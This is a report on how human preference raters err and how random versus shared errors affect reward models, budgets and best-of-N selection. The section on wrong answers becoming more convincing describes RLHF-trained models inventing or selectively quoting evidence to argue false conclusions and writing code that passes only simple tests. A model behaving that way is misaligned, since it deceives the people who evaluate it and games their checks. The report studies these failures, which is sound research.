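When a small panel votes, it can easily miss a minority view. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether to give up a job abroad to care for an ageing parent. On reflection, 80% of the population would prefer an answer that puts the user's own life first, and 20% would prefer one that puts duty to the parent first. Sixty paid minutes buy either three people for twenty minutes each or sixty people for one minute each.

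If 20% of people hold a minority view, a panel of three people chosen at random has a 51% chance of including none of them. There is a 38% chance that it includes exactly one, who either loses the vote or gives way in discussion. There is a 10% chance that it includes at least two, and the panel then reports the minority view as the majority's. Even a panel that records every vote can only report a minority share of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

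Among sixty people, about twelve (20%) should choose the answer about duty, and the recorded share will be between 10% and 30% in roughly 95% of samples. If hurry raises or lowers everyone's chance of choosing that answer by six percentage points, as Tinghög's trolley figures suggest it might, the expected share becomes 26% or 14%. Either figure is wrong, but it is still a substantial minority.

The same twelve votes could also come from careless mistakes. If everyone preferred the other answer but each person had a 20% chance of slipping, about twelve would still choose the answer about duty. Asking all sixty again a few days later would help distinguish the two explanations. If people's values were settled, about twelve would choose the answer about duty both times, whereas independent slips would produce only two or three such people. Asking again would double the paid time to 120 minutes.

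Repeated ratings can't separate a person's values from a mistake they make every time. Some of the twelve might favour the answer about duty because they believe its false claim that the parent has no right to home care. The buyer would have to give those raters time to check the claim, then see whether they still choose the same answer.

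## Errors that annotators share when they compare AI answers

Nobody can tell from a single preference label whether the rater judged well or was swayed by something superficial. The most damaging mistakes are feature-linked errors, which follow a recognizable feature of the answers, such as length, and so recur across items. Researchers have found several features that influence people who compare AI answers, but there is much less evidence that haste causes these errors.

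### Summaries that copied the source

In an early example from OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Freelancers working through the labelling company Scale AI read each text and picked the best of four summaries. After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

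By majority vote of three, the freelancers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They liked the first three sentences of the original text slightly more than the model's summaries.

Copying has an advantage, because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. When Ziegler and colleagues checked summaries for accuracy, the copying model was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19. The instructions told the freelancers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Still, Ziegler and colleagues had wanted the model to learn a different idea of quality. They point out that copying is very easy to check for, so raters who mainly check for it can work quickly. The idea that raters hurried is a guess, with no rating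 times to support it.

They also measured how often two people picked the same option out of four, both for the Reddit summaries and for a task of choosing the happiest continuation of a passage from a novel. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

| Who agreed | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two freelancers | 38% | 46% |
| A freelancer and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
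| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

If the freelancers had the same standards as the researchers but made mistakes more often, a freelancer would agree more with a researcher than with another freelancer. This happened with the continuations. With the summaries, freelancers agreed more with one another than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a criterion the researchers didn't have. The evidence is weak, since the eight-point gap is only about one and a half times its standard error.

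### Slower labelling under close supervision

In its next attempt, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI changed how raters worked. It paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. New raters practised on shared examples and learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest raters. Before comparing two summaries, and without seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they thought each one meant. This exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

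Two people who choose at random between two summaries agree 50% of the time. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%.

The training data took "thousands of labeler hours" and a lot of the researchers' time. The released dataset has about 65,000 comparisons, so two thousand hours would be just under two minutes per comparison, and five thousand would be less than five. This was expensive labelling by the standards of its time, but it was far less than twenty minutes per judgment. The project also changed pay, training, feedback and instructions, so the improvement can't be credited to time alone.

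After this training, most of the remaining disagreement between raters and researchers seems to vary independently from person to person. In the training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. A single rater agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. These figures are close to what we would expect if raters and researchers had a common view of which summary is better and each person independently matched it 83% of the time. Two people would then agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). A majority of three raters would match the common view 92% of the time and agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. But the researchers had trained the raters and kept those who agreed with them, so this calculation can't reveal errors that both groups made.

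The carefully supervised raters still preferred copied text, giving the first three sentences of a news article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the human-written summary. The researchers examined 143 of these cases, including 20 in which a rater had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written these summaries as highlights for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable.

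So the preference that looked careless in 2019 was probably at least partly sound. If raters disagree with a reference answer, a buyer should check that answer before blaming the raters.

### Longer answers

Length also explains some of the preference. The copied sentences were about 50% longer than the human-written summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues estimated the copied sentences' score at equal length, it fell from 6.23 to 5.68, only slightly above the human-written summaries' 5.54. In another test, some raters made small edits to improve summaries, and other raters compared the versions before and after editing. The second group preferred the improved version 84% of the time overall, but only 76% of the time when the edit had made it shorter.

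Preferring a longer summary isn't necessarily a mistake, because it can cover more of the text. To find out how much length itself matters, researchers have to make the worse answer the longer one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with legal documents in *JudgmentBench*. They had an AI model write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, using different instructions for each level, so they knew which document in a pair was meant to be better. Fifty-one lawyers took part, and they preferred the better document in 66.9% of their comparisons.

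The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the worse document to be longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They preferred the better document in only 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% of the original pairs.

To estimate the part played by length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points, then goes with length, and 7.0 points go with everything else:

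50 + 7.0 + 13.3 = 70.3

50 + 7.0 − 13.3 = 43.7

By this calculation, about two thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 43% to 94%, and the longer rewrites may have contained useful analysis that the originals lacked.

The lawyers' results also illustrate that averaging can reduce individual errors without correcting shared ones. An individual lawyer preferred the better document only two thirds of the time, but the combined judgments of 11 to 23 lawyers ranked the best level above the worst on 29 of the 30 tasks. In the altered pairs, however, the lawyers usually chose the longer document, which was supposed to be worse. If that is a mistake, asking more lawyers would tend to make the majority more reliably wrong.

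### Time spent and the better answer

A tight deadline can't explain why the lawyers preferred longer answers. Their instructions suggested a limit of twenty minutes per comparison, but they took a median of 1.9 minutes, so offering raters more time doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

Yang and colleagues also found that lawyers preferred the better document 64.9% of the time in evaluations that took less than the median time and 70.8% of the time in the rest. Because the lawyers set their own pace, this difference doesn't establish that slower judgment is more accurate. Those who took longer may have been more conscientious, or may have had tasks where the difference in quality was easier to see after reading everything.

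The better document was nearly always the longer one, so the slower evaluations could have scored higher because lawyers who read for longer gave more credit for length. Lawyers with at least twenty years of practice preferred the better document only 56% of the time, the lowest figure of any experience group. They may have judged quality less accurately, been less impressed by length, or had a different idea of good legal work from the one in the model's instructions.

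An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning lawyers to two or twenty minutes and including pairs in which the longer document is worse. Without random assignment, the six-point difference is only weak evidence that more time helps.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Raters also seem to favour a confident tone and agreement with the user. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or verbose. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A rater who can't check a claim may take confidence or agreement as a sign of truth. Some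 raters may simply value an agreeable manner, and more time to judge wouldn't change that.

These preferences matter more once a developer trains a model to satisfy them, because the model then produces more of whatever raters fail to catch. Wen and colleagues measured this on two tasks. In one, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They could see the text, the model's choice and its argument. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Pang and colleagues gave to quick and unhurried readers. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

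The researchers compared models before and after training on human feedback or a substitute for it. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their output more often and made more mistakes:

| Basis of the training | Time limit for evaluators | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong output approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed judgments of answers to QuALITY questions | 3 minutes | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
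| Public votes on chatbot answers | 3 minutes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

An error rate of 58.5% on a two-option question is worse than random guessing. The trained models had learned to invent supporting evidence or quote it selectively, and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. Evaluators who read only parts of a long text can easily all miss the same passage that contradicts the answer.

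The programming task shows more directly how people share an error. In a pilot, students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore replaced human ratings with a reward for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed on harder inputs, and ten more students who tested only simple inputs would have approved the same faulty programs.

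All evaluators of a given task had the same time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors extra time would have prevented. Extra time would probably help with the reading questions, since people who read the whole text can check the evidence. But the benefit may depend on when the extra time is given. The model in the first row of the table was trained on the judgments of people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, and its wrong answers still became more convincing to evaluators with three minutes.

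### Choices that people fail to recognize

Feature-linked errors are at least consistent from one day to the next, but many labels may record no stable preference at all. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 4 of each person's 20 comparisons, the page that asked for the explanation showed the answer the person had *rejected* and described it as the one they had selected. People failed to detect 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

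One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu made the swap after people had chosen, so it didn't affect the original label. The explanation page didn't show the two answers side by side, and people may quickly forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked but still pick the same one if they see both again. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. To measure directly whether people's choices are stable, researchers would have to repeat the same comparison on another day.

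If people with no firm preference choose almost at random, their errors are independent and averaging removes them. Wu argues that preferences also depend on how a question is presented. In that case, the answers of everyone who sees the same presentation may shift in the same direction, as the philosophers' answers did when the same programmes were described in terms of lives saved or deaths. The swap experiment can't show which kind of error is more common.

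A plausible explanation is weak evidence for a label. People took as long to explain swapped answers as to explain answers they had actually chosen, and their explanations were about the same length. If a buyer of labels asks annotators for reasons after they choose, and shows them only one answer, the buyer may get a fluent defence of the wrong answer.

### Stress as a possible shared cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that working conditions such as sustained stress or exposure to distressing material change what raters reward, which could also produce shared errors. Raters under strain might, for instance, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and strong emotional validation.

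Averaging many ratings would not remove such a change. Suppose 60% of calm raters prefer a measured answer to a validating one, but only 40% of strained raters do. If three quarters of the labels come from strained raters, the measured answer wins 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45% of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes the estimate of 45% more precise. This happens even if each rater's stress is unrelated to anyone else's. If raters are stressed at the same times, the effective number of raters also falls.

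So far this is a hypothesis. The paper sets out five predictions and a method for auditing publicly available models to test it, but presents no data from raters. It acknowledges that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference comparisons. Preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack records of workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier, so outsiders have little data for testing the hypothesis.

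Raters can also share a short deadline, and the same arithmetic would apply if it changed what they reward. Deadlines are much easier to study than stress, because a buyer can randomly assign raters different deadlines.

### What quality checks can catch

Buyers often judge labels by how well raters agree, but this can favour less accurate raters. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs. Raters who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair and are right on 80. If careful raters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on only about 82 pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). A majority vote of three raters would widen the gap in accuracy, because the careful raters would then be right on about 97 pairs and the others still on 80.

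Training and selecting raters by agreement can make shared errors worse. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, Scale AI tested freelancers on cases where several trusted raters had agreed, and removed those who did badly. This is a sensible way to find careless raters, but if the trusted raters share a preference for copied summaries, it also removes freelancers who lack it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking whether each rater's labels are consistent with one another, because two careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. In their model, a rater either considers a pair carefully or picks at random. A consistency check is good at catching random picks, but it would miss a rater who always chooses the longer answer.

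Test questions with known answers measure raters' accuracy independently of whether they agree with each other. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the answers to such questions must be certain, and that the questions must look like ordinary items so that raters don't try harder on them than on the rest. In an experiment with 90 raters, they compared realistic test questions with obvious ones that told people which option to select. Raters who got all the realistic questions right were more accurate on the rest of their work than raters who missed at least one. The gap was smaller for the obvious questions.

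The errors that test questions can detect depend on how the questions are chosen. Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to find pairs with a clear winner. On most of six datasets, the reward model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the pairs it was most certain about. These pairs are good for catching inattentive raters. But if the reward model and the human labellers all favour length, the "correct" answer may be the longer one in most of the selected pairs, and a rater with the same bias will pass. The researchers suggest having human experts screen the selected pairs, which would help if the experts check the content and don't merely confirm the reward model's choice.

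To detect whether a feature such as length or confidence misleads annotators, a buyer of ratings needs pairs in which the wrong answer has more of it. The buyer could pair a short, correct answer with a longer one with an invented date, or a hedged but accurate answer with a confident false one. This works only for features that someone has thought to test and for questions with a known answer, so it can't settle how much warmth or detail people should want.

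The buyer could also use the same pairs to test whether haste causes the error. It would randomly assign raters either three or twenty minutes, let both groups look things up, and compare how often each group chooses the correct answer. If both groups wrongly choose the longer answer equally often, paying for extra minutes won't fix the problem, and the buyer would do better to change the instructions.

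## What a reward model learns from random and from shared errors

Many pairs of answers get only one preference label, so a majority vote can't correct a mistaken one. Reward models still learn from such data because they average across pairs, so correct labels on many similar pairs can outweigh a mistaken label on one. This also removes some errors that remain after averaging several raters' labels on the same pair, but it can't remove errors linked to a feature of the answers, because those recur across pairs.

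### Averaging across items

Suppose a network has to learn how good one type of answer is on average, such as a recipe with numbered steps. It learns this from *N* recipes with *n* ratings each. The shared error on each recipe now has two parts. Raters may give every recipe with numbered steps the same undeserved bonus, which is a feature-linked error with square *F*. The rest varies from recipe to recipe, as when everyone overlooks a misprint in one of them, and has a mean square of *U*. Together, *F* and *U* make up the shared error *S* in the equation for an average. If *V* is again the mean square of one rating's private error,

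mean squared error = *F* + *U*/*N* + *V*/(*N* × *n*)

In the earlier example of two-minute ratings, *S* was 0.5 and *V* was 3.5. If 0.1 of the shared error is feature-linked and 0.4 is peculiar to single recipes, the results are:

| Recipes | Ratings of each | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.12 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.10 |

More ratings of the same recipe reduce only the private error. More recipes also reduce the error peculiar to each one. Neither brings the total below 0.10, because every recipe with numbered steps has the same bonus and nothing in the ratings marks it as a mistake. (The formula leaves out real differences in quality between recipes, and it assumes that the network treats them all as one type.)

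### Labels reversed at random

Preference labels need a slightly different calculation. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A with probability *p*, but slips reverse a fraction *e* of all labels, whatever the answers are like. A label can favour A because the rater preferred A and the label survived, which has probability *p*(1 − *e*), or because the rater preferred B and a slip reversed the label, which has probability (1 − *p*)*e*. The recorded probability is the sum:

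*p*′ = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *p*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½). As long as *e* is below one half, an answer that most careful raters prefer also wins most of the recorded labels. Its lead shrinks, and so does the gap between the two scores that best fit the labels. If 80% of careful raters prefer A, the figures are:

| Labels reversed | Recorded share for A | Fitted score gap |
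|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 |

Random reversals therefore raise the cost of labeling more than they mislead the reward model. With 30% of labels reversed, A's lead over an even split falls from 30 percentage points to 12, and a buyer needs about nine times as many labels to detect it with the same confidence.

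Random errors also make it harder to tell bad answers from terrible ones. If 30% of labels are reversed, no answer can be preferred in more than 70% of them, so the fitted reward gap between two answers can't exceed 0.85. An answer that 99% of careful raters would reject scores only 0.83 below the alternative, when it should score 4.6 below.

For some purposes, a reward model only needs to rank all answers correctly. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that ideal training on such a model's scores produces better answers on average than the starting model did, even if the scores are wrong. They also prove that certain penalties, which don't include the standard logarithmic one, recover the correct ranking from noisy labels.

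In their noise model, the error rate can depend on which of the two answers is truly better, but not on features such as length, and it must stay below one half. They mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. This annotator is wrong every time the older model's answer is better, so the error rate in those cases is 100%, which is above the limit.

### Training on corrupted labels

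Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in a public collection of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. One measure was accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer the higher score. Another was the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer's score exceeded the other's.

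Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required 32.6%. The formula above predicts that the margin halves at between about 15%, for pairs on which 95% of raters agree, and 25%, for nearly even pairs. The smaller model fits this range but the larger one doesn't, perhaps because the formula assumes a perfect fit and each model went through the data only once. Commercial reward models are usually much larger than either, so neither percentage is a safe guide to them.

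Accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The formula implies this, since accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. But even with 10% of labels reversed, the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, though some of those differences could come from retraining alone.

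Which pairs were mislabeled mattered more than how many. In one version, Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, and most of the signal survived. Reversing the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, reversing these close pairs changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random did. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs.

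This result is less alarming for quick ratings than it looks, because Wu reversed *every* label among the close pairs. Hurried raters probably do make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but if they merely found those pairs difficult, they would still get about half of them right. The experiment is closer to a shared bias that leads raters to misjudge close pairs than to ordinary uncertainty.

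Random reversals also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half the labels reversed, when they contain no information about preferences, the rank correlation was 0.39. Those labels can't have taught the network to favour length, so the tendency must come from the network or the way it was trained. Apparently, random errors can weaken what the network learns from raters and so give such a tendency more influence.

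### The claim that reward models tolerate 30% to 40% noise

Results like the small loss of accuracy have led to the claim that cheap labels are good enough. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reported that performance stayed unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. They used four public datasets and models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They reversed each label with the same probability, regardless of the other labels and of what the answers said, and errors of this kind are the most likely to average out.

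Even this kind of error affects reward models. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of labels, their models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model that kept 79% of a best accuracy of 70% would be right about 55% of the time, only five points above chance. The models' predicted probabilities also moved towards one half as the noise increased, as the formula implies.

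Real errors are spread unevenly across prompts. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than clear ones, and estimates of the noise in public datasets reach nearly 50%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a larger experiment with errors that depend on the pair. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters, so they knew the "true" score of every answer. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels for up to 300,000 pairs. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to a new question, and measured how much the true score improved.

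With error-free labels, the best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 multiplies that square root by only 1.4. The researchers then drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which gave 33.6% of the 300,000 pairs a different label. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit. This shows that additional noisy labels kept helping, but not that the noise did no harm. The researchers expect noisy labels to need larger datasets before the errors average out.

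Most of the errors in this experiment fell on close pairs, as they did when Wu reversed the pairs with the smallest margins, yet the outcomes were very different. One likely reason is that Wu made every label on those pairs wrong, while in this experiment the errors were independent and each label was more likely to be right than wrong. The Bradley–Terry formula always gives the better answer more than a 50% chance of winning, even on the closest pair.

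A third set of tests appears to cover shared errors, because it includes "systematic" noise. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, worked with labels on a seven-grade scale, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". Their systematic noise moved a label one grade up or down with equal probability. For comparison, they also replaced labels with grades chosen completely at random. The table gives the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

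| Labels altered | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one grade did no measurable harm. But a one-grade move can at most turn "slightly better" into a tie, so it never reverses a preference. Moves up and down also cancel out on average, except at the ends of the scale. In this report's terms, this is private error. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test the systematic error that worries critics of quick ratings, which would move labels towards the longer answer every time.

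Replacing labels at random is a harsher test, but it reverses a smaller share of preferences than the share of labels replaced. A random grade falls on the wrong side of the tie three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences.

The 30% to 40% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that a reward model's rankings can remain accurate despite many independent mistakes. Defenders of quick ratings can fairly cite it against the objection that hurried people are careless, but it doesn't address the objection that hurried people make the same mistakes as each other.

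### A bonus for length

The percentage of wrong labels is a poor measure of the damage if the errors follow a feature of the answers, such as length. In the earlier example, raters who always chose the longer answer were wrong on 20 of 100 pairs. If those errors had been random slips, a reward model with enough data could still learn the right order for every pair. Because the raters followed length, the model learns the wrong order for the 20 pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Its accuracy still looks perfect if the same raters label the test pairs.

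Most raters are less extreme and weigh length against other things. Let *q* be the true quality of an answer, *ℓ* its length, and *b* the amount by which all raters overvalue each unit of length. They then judge as if the quality were *q* + *bℓ*, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(*q*ᴬ − *q*ᴮ) + *b*(*ℓ*ᴬ − *ℓ*ᴮ)]))

As the data grow, the scores fitted to these choices converge on *q* + *bℓ*, quality plus a length bonus. They may differ from it by a constant, which doesn't affect comparisons.

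For example, suppose a short, correct answer is worth 1 more than a long, flawed one, but raters add 1.5 to the flawed answer for its length. The flawed answer then scores 0.5 higher, and raters choose the correct one only 38% of the time. Estimates of that share would typically fall between 28% and 47% with a hundred labels on such pairs, and between 37% and 39% with ten thousand, so the extra labels only make the wrong conclusion more certain.

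The labels also cannot show which part of the score is the bonus. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves this for a model in which each annotator has a personal bias towards some feature. If annotators judge overlapping sets of pairs, their votes show how much more biased one annotator is than another. But raising the feature's true value and lowering every annotator's bias by the same amount leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. A shared preference for length could therefore be a mistake, or longer answers could really be better.

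Ferrara and colleagues also measured the effect of training on biased votes. They signed each answer in a public dataset with a first name and simulated sixty annotators who tended to favour certain names. Between two otherwise equal answers, an annotator with the average bias would choose the one with the favoured name about 73% of the time. They then trained a small chatbot directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. Before this training, the chatbot signed with women's and men's names about equally often. Afterwards, it signed with a woman's name 96% of the time.

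Real annotators produced a similar but smaller effect. In a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 people, when one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Training on these judgments lengthened the small chatbot's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The same annotators favoured headings, bullet points and similar formatting just as strongly, yet training hardly increased the chatbot's use of it. A shared preference in the labels doesn't always show up in a chatbot's answers. Ferrara and colleagues' experiments don't explain why only the length preference did.

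Methods designed to handle disagreement between annotators did little against a bias the annotators shared. One method, which gives extra weight to groups of annotators whom the model serves badly, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift towards the favoured names. Ferrara and colleagues' own method, which estimates the bias as a separate term, removed 81% to 95% of the shift in names and about half of the lengthening. But someone has to name the feature and decide how much of it the chatbot should show. By default, the method keeps the starting model's rate, which may itself be wrong.

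Correcting for length bias can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer a longer answer. The bias in the labels can be slight. In two large public datasets, always choosing the longer answer matches only about 57% of people's choices. The same paper cites earlier work in which training strongly amplified such a slight bias.

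### Training and selection amplify what the labels overrate

The amplification comes from how developers train a chatbot on a reward model's scores. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength *λ* and one answer outscores another by *d*, ideal training multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving the first answer rather than the second by exp(*d*/*λ*).

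Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if a shared bias moves raters from an even split to 53%, the fitted gap grows by 0.12. With a *λ* of 0.1, the odds of the chatbot giving the favoured answer rise by a factor of 3.3. If it was equally likely to give either answer before, it now gives the favoured one 77% of the time, a shift of 27 points compared with 3 in the votes.

The same formula also amplifies real differences in quality, which is the purpose of the training. Random label errors mostly shrink the score gaps, and a developer can partly compensate by weakening the penalty. But a weaker penalty amplifies a length bonus as much as it amplifies quality.

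Developers can also leave the chatbot unchanged, have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-*N* selection, and it tends to pick answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the answers to a question vary in quality by about 1 point, the scoring errors also vary by about 1 point, and the two are unrelated and follow bell curves. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average, but its quality will be about 1.8 points above average, with scoring error making up the difference.

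If each judge's errors were independent of the others', and the scores of ten judges were averaged, the selected answer would be 2.4 points better than average and its score would overstate its quality by only 0.2 points. If all ten judges share the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the overstatement stays at 1.8 points. It would be 1.1 points if the answer were selected from ten candidates and 2.3 points if it were selected from a thousand.

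Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that choosing among *K* answers overstates quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, where *v* is the mean square of the error in the judges' average. This limit assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, and it excludes any constant error that affects all answers to the question equally.

In the bell-curve example, the selected answer still improves as the number of candidates grows, though by less than its score suggests. But in a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which Aouad and colleagues cite, real quality rose as optimisation continued, then stalled or declined.

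Wu used the corrupted reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with the model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, selection brought no improvement, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so they couldn't reveal the failure. Because the judging model was trained on the original human labels, this test couldn't detect biases in those labels.

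The same problem occurs in AI models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the number of candidate actions grew, picking the highest-scoring one increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Choosing at random among high-scoring candidates, with better odds for higher scores, reduced the problem only modestly.

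Tests with AI judges suggest that much of the error is shared in practice. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, but the answer with the highest average score was correct for only 10%. Averaging still did about three percentage points better than a single judge, and no more elaborate way of combining the scores was clearly better.

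## Dividing a labelling budget between items, raters and minutes

A labelling budget pays for a limited number of rater minutes. The number of items times raters per item times minutes per rating can't exceed that limit, so once the budget is fully used, increasing one means reducing another. An hour covers thirty pairs of answers with one two-minute rating each, ten pairs with three two-minute ratings each, or three pairs with one twenty-minute rating each.

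### More items or more raters per item

Suppose first that every rating takes the same time. The error in what a network learns about one type of answer is *F* + *U*/*N* + *V*/(*N* × *n*), where *N* is the number of items and *n* is the number of ratings per item. A fixed budget sets the total number of ratings, *N* × *n*, so the private error, *V*/(*N* × *n*), is the same however the buyer spreads them. The error specific to individual items, *U*/*N*, is smallest when every rating goes to a new item.

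Majority votes work in much the same way. Suppose hurried raters independently pick the worse answer of a pair 30% of the time. A majority of three is wrong only 22% of the time, so a buyer needs about 40% as many pairs to establish that one type of answer tends to be better. But each pair needs three labels, so the buyer pays for more labels overall.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, proved that labelling many items once beats labelling fewer items repeatedly when worker quality is above a threshold. Their method trains a model on the raw labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagrees with the model, and then retrains the model using these estimates. If some workers always answer correctly and others guess, the accurate workers will agree with the model more often, provided each has labelled enough items.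 The result probably needs a threshold because the labels have to be good enough to train a usable first model.

The proof assumes that a worker's chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true category, not on the particular item. This assumption fails when an item contains a persuasive falsehood that most hurried readers miss. It also fails when many workers share a preference for length. In that case the method could do harm, because the model would learn the preference and rate the workers who lack it as unreliable.

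In *Clean or Annotate* (2021), Chen, Yu and Bowman compared two ways of using 12,000 labels, either labelling 12,000 items once or labelling 4,000 items three times and taking the majority. Across four language tasks and three model sizes, the majority-vote data always gave worse results. The average scores for single labels and majorities were 81.5 and 80.4 on detecting offensive statements, and 58.7 and 56.9 on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

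They also tried a compromise, labelling 10,000 items once and then buying two more labels for each of the 1,000 items that the trained model found hardest to fit. It averaged 81.6 and 59.1, slightly better than single labels, although with the largest model single labels did better on offensive statements (86.0 against 85.4). Some of the reference labels were themselves majority votes of annotators, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes that most annotators share.

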